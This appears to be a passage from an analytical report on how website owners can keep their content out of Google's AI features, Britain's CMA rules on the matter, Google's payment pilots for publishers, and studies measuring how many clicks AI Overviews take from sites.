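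Grounding is easier to price. If Google used the article in 50,000 answers and paid one cent for each, the newspaper would receive $500, and payments would continue for as long as people kept asking. Guy Gadney, who runs a British AI studio and testified alongside Carter, complained that settlements like Anthropic's pay writers only once, whereas traditional licenses usually give them a share of later revenue. Payments for grounding could work more like those licenses.

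Google also has more to lose if publishers stop cooperating on grounding than on training. It can't answer questions about this week's water tests unless somebody reports them this week, so a newspaper can bargain by withholding its next article. Refusing training gives the newspaper less leverage, because earlier models have already learned from its old articles and the next model will be nearly as good without its content.

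## How website owners can refuse AI uses of their content

Until the summer of 2026, a newspaper couldn't keep its articles out of Google's AI answers without damaging its listing in ordinary search results, although it could refuse some kinds of AI training without that effect. Google now lets publishers leave the AI answers and stay in Search, and a British regulator requires it to offer that choice for answers shown in the UK.

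### A file that asks crawlers to stay away

AI and search companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find. The oldest way to refuse a crawler is robots.txt, a plain text file in a website's top-level folder. The engineer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted a formal version in 2022.

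Suppose the newspaper that investigated lead in school water wants to keep its investigations away from GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training text for OpenAI. It needs two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /investigations/
```

A crawler that follows robots.txt reads the file before it downloads anything else, looks for rules that apply to it, and skips the folders they list. But the file doesn't block access, so the newspaper's server will still send the article to any program that requests it. To enforce its rules, the newspaper would have to program the server to refuse certain visitors or put the article behind a login.

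Robots.txt has limited legal force in the United States. In December 2025, in one of the copyright cases against OpenAI, Judge Stein dismissed a claim that ignoring the file amounted to breaking a digital lock. He compared it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A publisher can still sue over the copying itself, but the outcome then depends on fair use. The European Union gives such signals more weight, because its exception for commercial text and data mining doesn't apply to works whose owners have properly reserved their rights.

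### Google's four controls

Googlebot is the crawler that gathers pages for Google Search. If a site uses robots.txt to block it from a page, Google can't read that page, so it has no fresh copy to summarize or train on. Google may still list the page's address if other sites link to it, but few people would click on a result without a description.

Website owners can use a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended to refuse the use of their content for training future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex, Google's AI service for businesses. Google-Extended has no crawler of its own. As PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* explains, Google's ordinary crawlers still fetch the page. The entry only tells Google what it may do with the copy. Because the same crawler visits whether or not a site has opted out, owners can't tell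 from their own records whether Google is respecting the choice.

Preview limits are tags in a page's code. Website owners can use one of them, "nosnippet", to tell Google not to show any text from the page under its headline. Others cap the length of the extract or exclude a particular passage. Google says in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that its preview controls also apply to AI Overviews.

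The newest control is a setting in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. Google began testing it in June 2026 and started a worldwide rollout on 31 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). Owners can choose whether to include their sites in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's personalized feed of articles. Sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*.

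| Control | What it stops | What the site loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google's crawling for Search, and so any grounding or training that relies on new copies | Nearly all its traffic from Google Search |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex; under the UK rule, also training of the models behind AI search features | Its place as a source in the Gemini app, but not its search listing |
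| Preview limits | Display of the restricted text in search results, and its use in AI Overviews | Some or all of the extract that persuades people to click |
| Search generative AI control | Appearing in AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features, and grounding their answers | All clicks and impressions from those features |

An impression is one appearance of a link or article in front of a user, whether or not the user clicks on it.

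### Two years without a way out

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. For the next two years, a site could not opt out of them without harming its ordinary search listing. Google-Extended didn't cover them because Google treated them as part of Search. A newspaper could use "nosnippet", but then its headline would appear without a description among competitors that had one. It could also block Googlebot, but then it would almost disappear from Search.

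Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over this arrangement in September 2025. PPC Land (2026) summarizes its claim as systematic coercion of publishers to supply content for AI systems that reduce their traffic. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google had used publishers' content for AI without proper payment or a workable opt-out.

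Even the opt-out from training covered less than many publishers assumed. In May 2025 Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search. He confirmed that after DeepMind passed a Gemini model to the search division, that division could train it further on content from publishers that had opted out, as long as the result was for use in Search. DeepMind itself had removed opted-out content, which cut one body of training text from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion, according to a document that government lawyers showed at the hearing.

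Google gave a technical reason for not letting website owners keep a page out of AI answers while still ranking it in ordinary results. PPC Land reports that in February 2026 a senior Google executive called this a "huge engineering project". Google began testing such a control four months later, after the British regulator had published a proposal to require one, so the delay was probably due to Google's priorities as well as the engineering.

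### What Britain now requires

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This designation is for companies with lasting market power and doesn't imply wrongdoing. It allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct, and the CMA imposed its first on 3 June 2026. The binding text is in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, and the reasons are in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

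Google must let anyone who publishes on the web withhold content from training and grounding, inside and outside Search. For grounding in Search, the control must work for a single directory or page. The newspaper could withhold its water investigation but leave its restaurant listings in AI Overviews. Google objected that page-level control would mean constantly re-crawling the web. The CMA had seen no evidence of that, but it gave Google until 3 March 2027 to introduce page-level control. Most of the other rules took effect on 3 December 2026.

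These rights cover AI answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An American newspaper can therefore rely on them for its readers in the UK, but they don't cover answers shown in the US. It can use Google's Search Console setting there only because Google chose to offer the setting worldwide.

The CMA also closed the gap that Collins had described. It hadn't originally planned to cover fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Google argued that fine-tuning doesn't replace visits to websites because it teaches a model how to process information, not what current information to display (Press Gazette's *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google in UK*). Publishers replied that Google could rely more on fine-tuning if they refused grounding. The CMA agreed, and Google said it could comply without building another control. Using Google-Extended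 should now also keep a site out of future training for AI search features.

Google has to take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give users a clear way to reach them. Many publishers wanted the rule to require "prominent" credit or set a minimum standard, but the CMA thought dictating a design could make Search worse for users. The rule is hard to enforce because a small link icon at the end of a paragraph might count as clear.

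The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* call for Google to report impressions, clicks and the click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click). Google must report these figures for its AI features separately from those for ordinary search results, though it may combine AI Overviews with AI Mode. It must also label visits that come from AI features, so publishers can check whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often, without relying on Google's measure of quality.

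Google is not allowed to punish a site for opting out, for example by ranking it lower or removing its snippets. The ban also applies outside the UK, because the CMA recognized that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries. But under the CMA's notes, whether Google has punished a site depends partly on what Google intended, and the CMA accepts that opting out may have side effects on ranking that Google can't control. If an opted-out site slips from third place to sixth, its owner will struggle to show whether Google intended it.

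The ban also protects only a site's position among the ordinary results. Guardian Media Group told the CMA that Google had been giving AI Overviews more prominence on its results page and traditional search results less. A newspaper could keep its top ranking and still lose readers if Google placed a longer AI answer above it.

Under the 2024 Act, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, with further daily penalties if a breach continues. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be over $40 billion, though a fine near that size is unlikely. The requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

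### What the CMA left out

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then admit the search crawler, block the AI crawler at its own server, and check its own records to see which crawlers had visited. The CMA considered this about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Googlebot made up about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and a second crawler on that scale would add a small cost for each of a very large number of sites. The CMA also noted that Google could still pass pages from one use to another internally, so someone would have to check its systems either way.

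Separate crawlers would let a site refuse to give Google a page for AI at all, unless the site also wanted the page in Search. With the current controls, a newspaper gives Google the full article and relies on Google and the CMA to make sure its choice is respected. The CMA is right that separate crawlers wouldn't reveal what Google does with a page it has already copied. It declined to order an independent audit at the start, but it can commission one later if it has concerns.

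Publishers also failed to get a separate control for each AI feature. Google says that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one product, and the CMA feared that too many options would confuse people. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, wanted separate choices for grounding, training and fine-tuning because each has a different economic value. Outside Search, Google-Extended still combines training and grounding, so a newspaper that wants links from the Gemini app must also accept training. Google argues that this prevents free riding, in which a publisher takes the traffic from grounding but withholds the training text that makes the product possible.

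The requirement doesn't set payment terms. Some respondents doubted that publishers could afford to leave AI Overviews and asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations and says it will bring forward further measures "if needed".

### Can an opt-out make a market?

Google argues that such controls enable markets to work. If owners can withdraw their content, an AI company that wants it has to offer something in return. This argument was weak when owners couldn't leave AI Overviews without damaging their search listings, because being unable to refuse left them little to bargain with. It is stronger now, but it still depends on owners knowing about the controls, on withdrawal actually taking the content away, and on other AI companies respecting the same choice.

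Inclusion by default favors Google, which treats a site as available even if its owner has never opened Search Console. Guardian Media Group asked the CMA for opt-in controls, under which Google would have to persuade each publisher to take part. Google's best defense is that search engines have always included sites unless their owners object. The index covers billions of websites, many with owners nobody could reach, and an opt-in rule would exclude plenty of small sites whose owners would welcome the visitors.

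That defense works better for links than for summaries. Most owners can safely be presumed to want a link, because it brings them readers. A summary may satisfy readers before they click, so the owner's consent is harder to presume. The CMA left the question to the British government's separate work on copyright. Magali Eben, who teaches competition law at the University of Glasgow, questions this separation in a paper introduced in CREATe's *New working paper* (2026). She asks whether competition authorities are trying to reshape the bargaining without fully accounting for what each side is entitled to under copyright law. If publishers already have a right to refuse AI uses, the CMA's opt-out makes them claim it; otherwise, the opt-out gives them a new advantage.

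Opting out also doesn't remove content from models already trained on it. Google told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly remove text from the models behind its AI search features, and the CMA doesn't require it to.

The British rule bars Google from knowingly paying somebody else to crawl a site that has opted out, but Google may still get the site's content from open-source datasets that "obtained content legally". Publishers dispute whether some of these datasets are legal, as Digital Content Next did in its letter to Common Crawl. The rule's protection therefore depends partly on the copyright questions that the CMA tried to avoid.

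Other AI companies may ignore a refusal. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, reported that it had set up new sites, barred all crawlers from them in robots.txt, and then asked the AI search company Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that the company was disguising a crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is different from a crawler building a database.

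Google's documentation similarly says that programs fetching a page at a user's request generally ignore robots.txt. That makes sense for a tool that checks whether your own website works, but it could become a large exception if people start using AI agents to read the news for them. The CMA says it will monitor how agents affect Google's use of publishers' content.

If many AI companies ignored these signals, the market Google describes would be weaker. A company that honored a refusal would have to pay for the article or go without it, while a competitor that ignored the refusal took it for free. Google made a related complaint to the CMA, saying that parts of the requirement could restrict it more heavily than its close AI rivals.

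Google prefers a common technical standard to national rules, and Erickson says the company is working on one with the IETF. An IETF group has drafted a way for site owners to state a preference about AI training in robots.txt, with a line such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". With a shared vocabulary, the newspaper would not have to learn the name of every new crawler. The CMA has said it will reconsider its page and directory rules if a suitable industry standard emerges.

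The IETF can't make anyone obey its standards. Robots.txt has been available for three decades, but it didn't give publishers a way to opt out of AI Overviews. They got one after a regulator with the power to fine Google proposed to require it. A standard would be most useful if a law required companies to follow it.

### Who has opted out

Few large publishers appear to have left Google's AI features. At a Press Gazette event on 30 June, publishing executives heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried leaving. More than four months later, Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*). The Economist hadn't tested the opt-out either. Publishers didn't want to switch off a source of readers before they knew how large it was, and some were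 reluctant to experiment just before Black Friday.

Better figures should come with Google's first compliance report to the CMA, which is due by 3 January 2027 and must include data on how publishers use each control. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary of the report or a version without confidential details.

One site opted out, partly to measure what it would lose. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that the site estimated AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks and saw a possible lift in its regular listings. If a site with 100,000 monthly clicks lost 21,000 of them, clicks on its remaining listings would have to rise by about 27% to make up for the loss. One site's results can't show what would happen to a national newspaper, especially since AI features may help a specialist site more than a news site whose stories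 they can summarize in a paragraph.

Google added clicks and click-through rates to its AI reports on 1 December, two days before the British deadline (Southern (2026), *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features had a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, examined a small, unrepresentative group of sites, most of which did not have a higher rate in the AI features. Every site in the group gained AI impressions between the two periods compared, but click-through rates fell on most of them.

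Even a high click-through rate wouldn't be enough to decide whether to opt out. Suppose 1,000 people see an AI answer that links to the newspaper and 50 click. The rate is 5%, but the newspaper still doesn't know whether 30 or 200 would have clicked if Google had shown only ordinary links. It could find out more by withdrawing one section of its website for a few months and comparing its traffic with that of similar sections that stayed in. But the test could hurt a publisher's chances of a deal with Google, which has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI partnerships if they opt out of AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*).

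## How Google pays publishers for AI uses

Google has four programs that pay publishers for displaying or using their work, and it buys specialized material in separate deals. It usually says how many publications take part, but it doesn't disclose what it pays them.

| Program | What Google pays for | Who takes part | How Google sets the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Showcase | Featuring a publisher's articles in Google News | More than 2,800 partners in 33 countries | Private contracts |
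| Extended News Previews | Displaying press content in Search, including its AI features | More than 5,500 European publications | Offers based partly on how often a site appears and on advertising revenue |
| News AI pilot | Extra content rights, delivery of articles and experimental AI features | About 400 publications | Private contracts |
| AI contribution pilot | Pages that contribute "significantly" to AI answers | About 100 publishers | Google's own monthly calculation, with no published formula |
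| Deals for non-public content | Access to and delivery of creative, educational and other specialized material | Companies that Google selects | Private contracts |

The figures for News Showcase and Extended News Previews come from Erickson's June post. Adding up the participants would give a misleading total, because one newspaper can belong to several programs and one company can own dozens of newspapers.

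### Two programs that predate AI answers

Google launched News Showcase in 2020 and has paid news publishers at least $1 billion through it. Officially, Google is buying articles for Google News, but Press Gazette says many people saw the program as a goodwill or lobbying measure. If they were right, the fees don't reliably show how much Google values the articles.

Extended News Previews has a firmer legal basis in the EU's separate right for press publishers. When Google introduced the program in 2022, it said it based its offers partly on how often a news site appeared in results and on the advertising revenue from pages that showed the site's previews. The payments now also cover display in Search's AI features, so a French newspaper can earn a fee when its article appears in an AI Overview. American newspapers have no such program to join.

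Basing fees on advertising revenue helps Google if news attracts few advertisements. In *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025), Google reported that when it removed European news from the results of 1% of its users in eight EU countries, its advertising revenue from Search didn't change and people used Google only 0.8% less. Google ran the experiment while negotiating copyright payments, and said it wanted to correct reports that "vastly overestimate" the value of news to the company.

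The result is useful evidence about advertising, but it doesn't show that news is worth nothing to Google. The experiment removed European news for a small group of users for a limited time. If everyone lost it permanently, some people might get used to starting their searches elsewhere. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of fresh reporting for AI answers.

### The News AI pilot

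Google sought about 20 national news organizations for an AI partnership, according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks News Publishers For AI Initiative*. It announced the pilot in December 2025 with partners including The Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post. The pilot had more than 200 publications by June 2026 and 400 by mid-October, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). CNN, the Financial Times and Axios were among the new members, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google's AI news program* (2026). The Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026) reports that local outlets also joined.

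In the pilot, Google pays for content it uses in new features, such as audio briefings and "article overviews". An article overview summarizes one story, unlike an AI Overview in Search, which answers a question and often draws on several websites. In the version PPC Land describes, The Washington Post's Google News page showed an AI-written preview of a story with a prominent link to the full article.

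Google also pays for what it calls "specialized delivery methods", such as an API that lets a publisher's computers send articles directly to Google's. Separately, Google has arranged for the Associated Press, South Korea's Yonhap, Indonesia's Antara and Brazil's Estadão to supply real-time information to the Gemini app.

In October, Google acknowledged paying for the "delivery and use" of articles to develop AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). "Use" covers more than "access", the word Google prefers when discussing training. But by paying to use articles in a new feature, Google hasn't admitted that AI Overviews or training require a license.

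On 25 June, the day Google published its policy paper, The Information reported that Google was asking members of the pilot for broad rights over their content. Those rights could include training AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). Publishers that refused to join would eventually lose the annual fee they received for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that program, which appears to be News Showcase.

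The report relied on one unnamed source, so it's better to read these terms as Google's opening position than as the text of every contract. In response, a Google spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the terms, but said that the company had been "expanding our partnerships" as people's news preferences changed, and was working with many kinds of publishers to find out how AI could attract more engaged audiences. MediaPost's *Google Eyes Broader Publisher Licensing* (2026) also says Google wanted permission to train models.

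Google has reasons to request a right it says it doesn't need. A contract can cover paywalled articles and countries that have no fair use doctrine, and it would protect Google if American courts eventually ruled against it. A yearly fee would be a problem for publishers because trained models keep what they have learned, so Google can't easily give back what it paid for.

Tobitt reported a threat to exclude publishers that opted out of AI Overviews. Doing so would add another condition and take back by contract a choice that Britain's competition regulator had given publishers weeks earlier.

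The conditions together create a problem for publishers that already depend on a News Showcase fee. They would have to join the new pilot to keep getting money from Google, and then stay in AI Overviews to remain eligible. Google could fairly say that the second condition is reasonable on its own, because it makes little sense to pay for AI rights to articles that a publisher withholds from Google's main AI product.

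### The AI contribution pilot

The AI contribution pilot pays websites for grounding. It first drew public attention in April 2026, when links to it appeared in Google's support pages. At the time, Search Engine Roundtable guessed in *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) that it was a new way to measure how often AI answers cited a site. In September, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) revealed that the pilot involved payments.

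Google invites a website to take part, and the owner accepts the terms in Search Console. A panel there shows estimated monthly earnings and some history. Google pays the owner by bank transfer, but taxes and minimum payment amounts can make the payment differ from the estimate. The owner can leave at any time.

Google pays a publisher when a page "contributes significantly" to an answer in the Gemini app, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google's help document, quoted in *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026), counts only contributions made at the stage when web content can influence what the model writes. A page doesn't qualify if Google only links to it or uses it to confirm a fact after generating the answer.

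Google may link to a site in an AI answer without owing it money. Suppose a parent asks whether the water in the town's schools is safe. The local newspaper may earn something if the model bases its answer on the newspaper's investigation, but it earns nothing if the model writes the answer from other pages and Google then adds the newspaper as a supporting link.

Davies and Guaglione found that Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, many of them outside the news business. The program appealed more to small and medium-sized sites than to large publishers, perhaps because a small site can accept standard terms without hiring a lawyer, while a large publisher may hope to negotiate better ones.

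Later that month, The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* put the number of participants at roughly 100. The payments vary enormously. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quotes its findings:

- One early participant was earning more than $1 million a year.
- A publisher that had joined a few months earlier had received $50,000 to $60,000.
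- Some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

The Information wrote that payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue for "several small to midsize" sites, so the 0.1% in Schwartz's headline is not an average for all 100. At that rate, a site with $2 million a year in advertising revenue would receive less than $2,000 a year.

Participants also told The Information that they didn't know how Google calculated the payments, which rose and fell from month to month without explanation. One executive thought Google was testing an arrangement in which it uses publishers' content and decides what that content is worth. Other publishers hoped to learn what content was valuable for Google's AI and write more of it.

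Google told Digiday that the program was an early pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content, and that the payments came on top of the traffic and tools it already provided. Critics called the program a legal fig leaf, and Google could point to it when a regulator asks whether publishers get paid. But the program also carries some legal risk for Google, because if the payments grew, publishers could cite them in court as evidence of a market for grounding.

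It is also a change from Google's position in October 2024, when a spokesperson said the company would not share advertising revenue with publishers cited in AI Overviews (Fortune, 2024). Google now pays some of them, though it hasn't said the money is a share of advertising revenue.

### Four ways to set a price

How an AI company pays a publisher can matter as much as the rate. The company can pay a lump sum, or it can pay each time it crawls a page, uses the page in an answer, or judges that the page contributed to an answer.

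In an example with invented numbers, Google retrieves the water investigation for 1,000 answers in one month and judges its contribution significant in 100 of them. The newspaper earns $10 if Google pays 1 cent per use, but only $5 if it pays 5 cents per significant contribution.

The contribution rate that would match the payment per use is:

rate per use ÷ share of uses judged significant = 1 cent ÷ 0.10 = 10 cents

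A publisher's payment therefore depends on how Google defines "significant" as well as on the rate. If Google tightened the definition so that only 50 answers qualified, the newspaper's $5 would fall to $2.50 at the same rate. In the actual pilot, publishers know neither the rate nor the share of uses that qualify.

There is still a good argument for paying by contribution. If Google paid for every retrieved page, a website could make money by publishing hundreds of pages that Google's system often fetched but that added nothing to the answers. Ten sites that rewrote a newspaper's investigation could each earn as much as the newspaper. With a good measure of contribution, Google would pay less for padding, though it might have trouble distinguishing the original from the copies.

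Payment by crawl is easier to check because the publisher's own server records each visit. Cloudflare, the internet traffic company, began testing such a system in July 2025. When an AI crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can reply with a "payment required" message and the website owner's chosen price. If the crawler's operator agrees to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page and collects the money.

The number of crawls is a poor measure of how much an AI company uses an article. If Google fetched the water investigation 20 times at 1 cent a visit, the newspaper would earn 20 cents, whether Google used the article in ten answers or a million. Charging Googlebot is also risky, because the newspaper could lose its place in Search if Google declined to pay.

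A lump sum is the most predictable form of payment. If the newspaper had a lump-sum deal for $120 a year, it would receive that amount even if nobody asked about school water. But it would receive no more if the story became national news and appeared in a million answers. Lump sums also take time to negotiate, which favors publishers large enough to justify the effort.

Google already shares advertising revenue with publishers through AdSense, which places advertisements on their websites. AdExchanger's *Google AdSense Changes Publisher Payouts; The Costs (And Gains) Of Generative AI* reports that publishers keep about 68% of what advertisers spend. Publishers can't verify every step of the calculation, but they know what share Google has promised them. Google could also announce what share of the advertising revenue from AI answers it will pay out, and divide that money among the contributing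 sites.

### How to measure a contribution

Google hasn't explained how it measures contribution. One method would be to remove a page from the material given to the model, generate the answer again, and see how much it changes. If the answer about school water loses the test results when the newspaper's article is removed, the article contributed to the original answer.

The method fails when two pages contain the same facts. Suppose a television station has rewritten the newspaper's investigation, and the system retrieves both versions. Removing either one barely changes the answer, because the model can use the other. Each page therefore gets a contribution close to zero, although the answer depends entirely on having one of them.

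A standard solution from economics is the Shapley value. It imagines adding the pages one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each page with the average improvement it makes. With only these two pages, there are two orders:

1. The newspaper's article comes first and gets all the credit, because the station's version adds nothing new.
2. The station's version comes first and gets all the credit.

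On average, each page gets half. That is better than zero, but the newspaper spent months on the investigation, and the station may have spent an hour rewriting it. A formula based only on the text given to the model can't account for who did the reporting.

The full calculation also takes a lot of computation. Ten retrieved pages can form 1,024 combinations, so an exact measurement could require 1,024 versions of a single answer. Researchers have found approximations that require less. ContextCite, a 2024 method from MIT, removes random pieces of the source text and measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer without them. A few dozen tests can give a reasonable estimate of each piece's influence. Google could reduce the computation further by testing only a sample of questions.

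*Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that sites tend to earn more from subjects with keen audiences but little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming. This is weak evidence that Google gives more credit to pages it can't easily replace, because those sites may simply cover subjects that people often ask AI about.

If Google does reward pages that are hard to replace, general news could earn little. Dozens of outlets may report the same speech within minutes, and removing any one report would hardly change the AI's answer. The local water investigation would earn more per answer until other outlets copied it, though far fewer people would ask about it.

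Outsiders can't check any of this because they don't have Google's records. To reproduce one judgment, a publisher would need the user's question, all the pages the system retrieved (including those from its extra searches), the exact version of the model, and the rule for deciding what was significant. Asking the same question again can't replace this information because the model may retrieve different pages and write a different answer.

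Google's other reports don't provide the missing information. *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes figures on how often a site appears in AI features, but an appearance doesn't count as a contribution under the pilot's rules. So a newspaper with 10,000 appearances and $5 in earnings can't tell whether Google set a low rate, found few contributions, or made a mistake.

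Google has a reasonable case for keeping some of the formula secret. If it published every detail, websites would write pages to suit the formula, just as they have long tried to manipulate search rankings. But Google could tell each publisher how many of its answers qualified and the average payment per answer without explaining how the model reached its judgments. It could also let an independent auditor inspect a sample in confidence.

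### What other AI companies pay

Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and other rivals have made with major news publishers, according to Davies and Guaglione. Most companies keep the prices private, so the best-known figures come from press reports.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay the Journal's owner, News Corp, more than $250 million over five years, an average of more than $50 million a year. Part of that would be credits for using OpenAI's technology. In July 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Amazon's agreement covers training AI models and displaying summaries and short extracts in products such as Alexa.

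The Amazon payments equal roughly 1% of The New York Times' 2024 revenue. Several of the smaller sites in Google's contribution pilot received less than a tenth of that percentage, measured against their advertising revenue alone. The comparison is partly unfair to Google, because Amazon bought training rights and the pilot pays only for grounding. The New York Times also has a famous name, a huge archive and enough money to sue, none of which a gaming website is likely to have.

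Other companies have tried to pay publishers according to use. In November 2025, the magazine publisher People Inc. announced a deal to earn money when Microsoft's AI used its content. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, called this "a la carte", in contrast to the company's "all-you-can-eat" deal with OpenAI. In February 2026, Microsoft opened a wider marketplace where publishers set their own terms and receive reports on how AI products use their work. Google's contribution pilot doesn't let publishers set terms or give them these reports.

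Perplexity announced a revenue-sharing plan in August 2025. It set aside $42.5 million for publishers and promised them 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a $5 monthly subscription. Payments would depend on reader visits, citations in search answers and AI agents' use of articles. At $4 a month per subscriber, a million subscribers would generate $48 million a year for publishers to share. Perplexity's published percentage is easier to understand than Google's monthly figure, but publishers could still earn more from a tiny share of a much larger company's revenue.

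ProRata, a startup that develops technology for tracing AI answers to their sources, comes closest to Google's idea. It promised publishers half of the revenue from its search engine, Gist, and divided that half according to how much each source contributed. Publishers would still have to trust ProRata's measurements, but they would know what share of the revenue the company had agreed to give up.

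## Whether publishers can bargain for a fair price

Google proposes a "value exchange" with publishers but doesn't say how much they should get. People who argue about the amount use at least three standards of fairness, which can produce prices for the same newspaper that differ more than tenfold.

### Three meanings of "fair"

Under the first standard, a fair price is what AI companies would pay in a competitive market, where several of them wanted a publisher's articles and the publisher could safely refuse any of them. Under the second, it is the amount that would leave the publisher as well off as it was before AI answers. Under the third, it is a share of what the AI company earns from answers that use the publisher's work.

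Take a regional newspaper, with these invented numbers:

- Google Search sends it 2 million visits a month.
- It earns $8 in advertising per thousand visits.
- AI answers take away 30% of those visits.
- Google uses its articles in 600,000 AI answers a month and earns 2 cents from each.
- Publishers get half of that money, and this newspaper supplied a quarter of the material in those answers.
- Other outlets cover most of the same stories, so losing this newspaper would make Google's answers worth only $300 a month less.

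The newspaper's search visits earn 2,000,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000 = $16,000 a month. Losing 30% of them costs it $4,800, so Google would have to pay that much for the newspaper to break even. The newspaper's share of the value is 600,000 × $0.02 × ½ × ¼ = $1,500. In a competitive market Google would pay at most $300, because no buyer pays more for something than the value it adds.

The market price of a publisher's work could also be well above its lost revenue. For example, a newsletter that is the only publication covering a county's courts may have few search visits to lose, but any AI company that wants to answer questions about those courts needs its reporting.

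All three standards have problems. Compensation assumes that Google owed publishers their old level of traffic, but a publisher has no right to readers who find a better source. A share of value requires somebody to decide how large the share should be. The market price can fall below the cost of reporting, because repeating a story costs much less than discovering it.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) criticizes the focus on lost traffic for another reason, which is that articles also help models learn to write and reason, and keep their answers accurate and current. That is true, but it doesn't establish how much publishers should be paid. If an answer needs both a good model and a good article, the developer and the newspaper can each claim that the answer would be worthless without them, but they can't both collect its full value.

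### How many clicks AI Overviews take

Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 Google searches. Particle News reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 15% of searches without an AI summary and 8% of searches with one. They clicked a link inside the summary 1% of the time.

Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to The Deep Dive (2025). This objection is partly reasonable, because Google doesn't show summaries at random and may show them more often for simple questions that people would have settled without clicking. Most industry studies have a similar weakness because they compare traffic before and after AI Overviews arrived, when other things were changing too. Their estimates of lost traffic range from about 25% to about 50% for some publishers or kinds of search.

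Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed this problem with a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google's normal page. The rest used AI Mode, but so many dropped out that their results are only suggestive.

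| Over two weeks | Normal Google | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where Google had an overview to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no overview to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. The table also weakens Google's objection to Pew. When the overviews were hidden, people clicked almost as often in searches that would have triggered one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66), so the type of question explains little of the difference.

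Agarwal and Sen later revised the reduction to 39.8%, PPC Land reports. They also tested Google's claim that AI Overviews send websites better visitors, and found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left. People didn't find searching any harder without the overviews, and over 95% of them noticed no change or weren't sure.

This is the best evidence so far, but it covers only paid volunteers using Chrome on desktop computers. It also can't show what would happen if Google moved the overviews down the page. Clicks fell only when the overview was at the top, as it was in more than 80% of cases, but Google may put it there for particular kinds of question.

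Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, before and after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. Germany didn't get them until 2025. Average monthly search visits changed as follows:

- English: from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3% of the earlier level
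- German: from 624 to 557, or 89.2% of the earlier level

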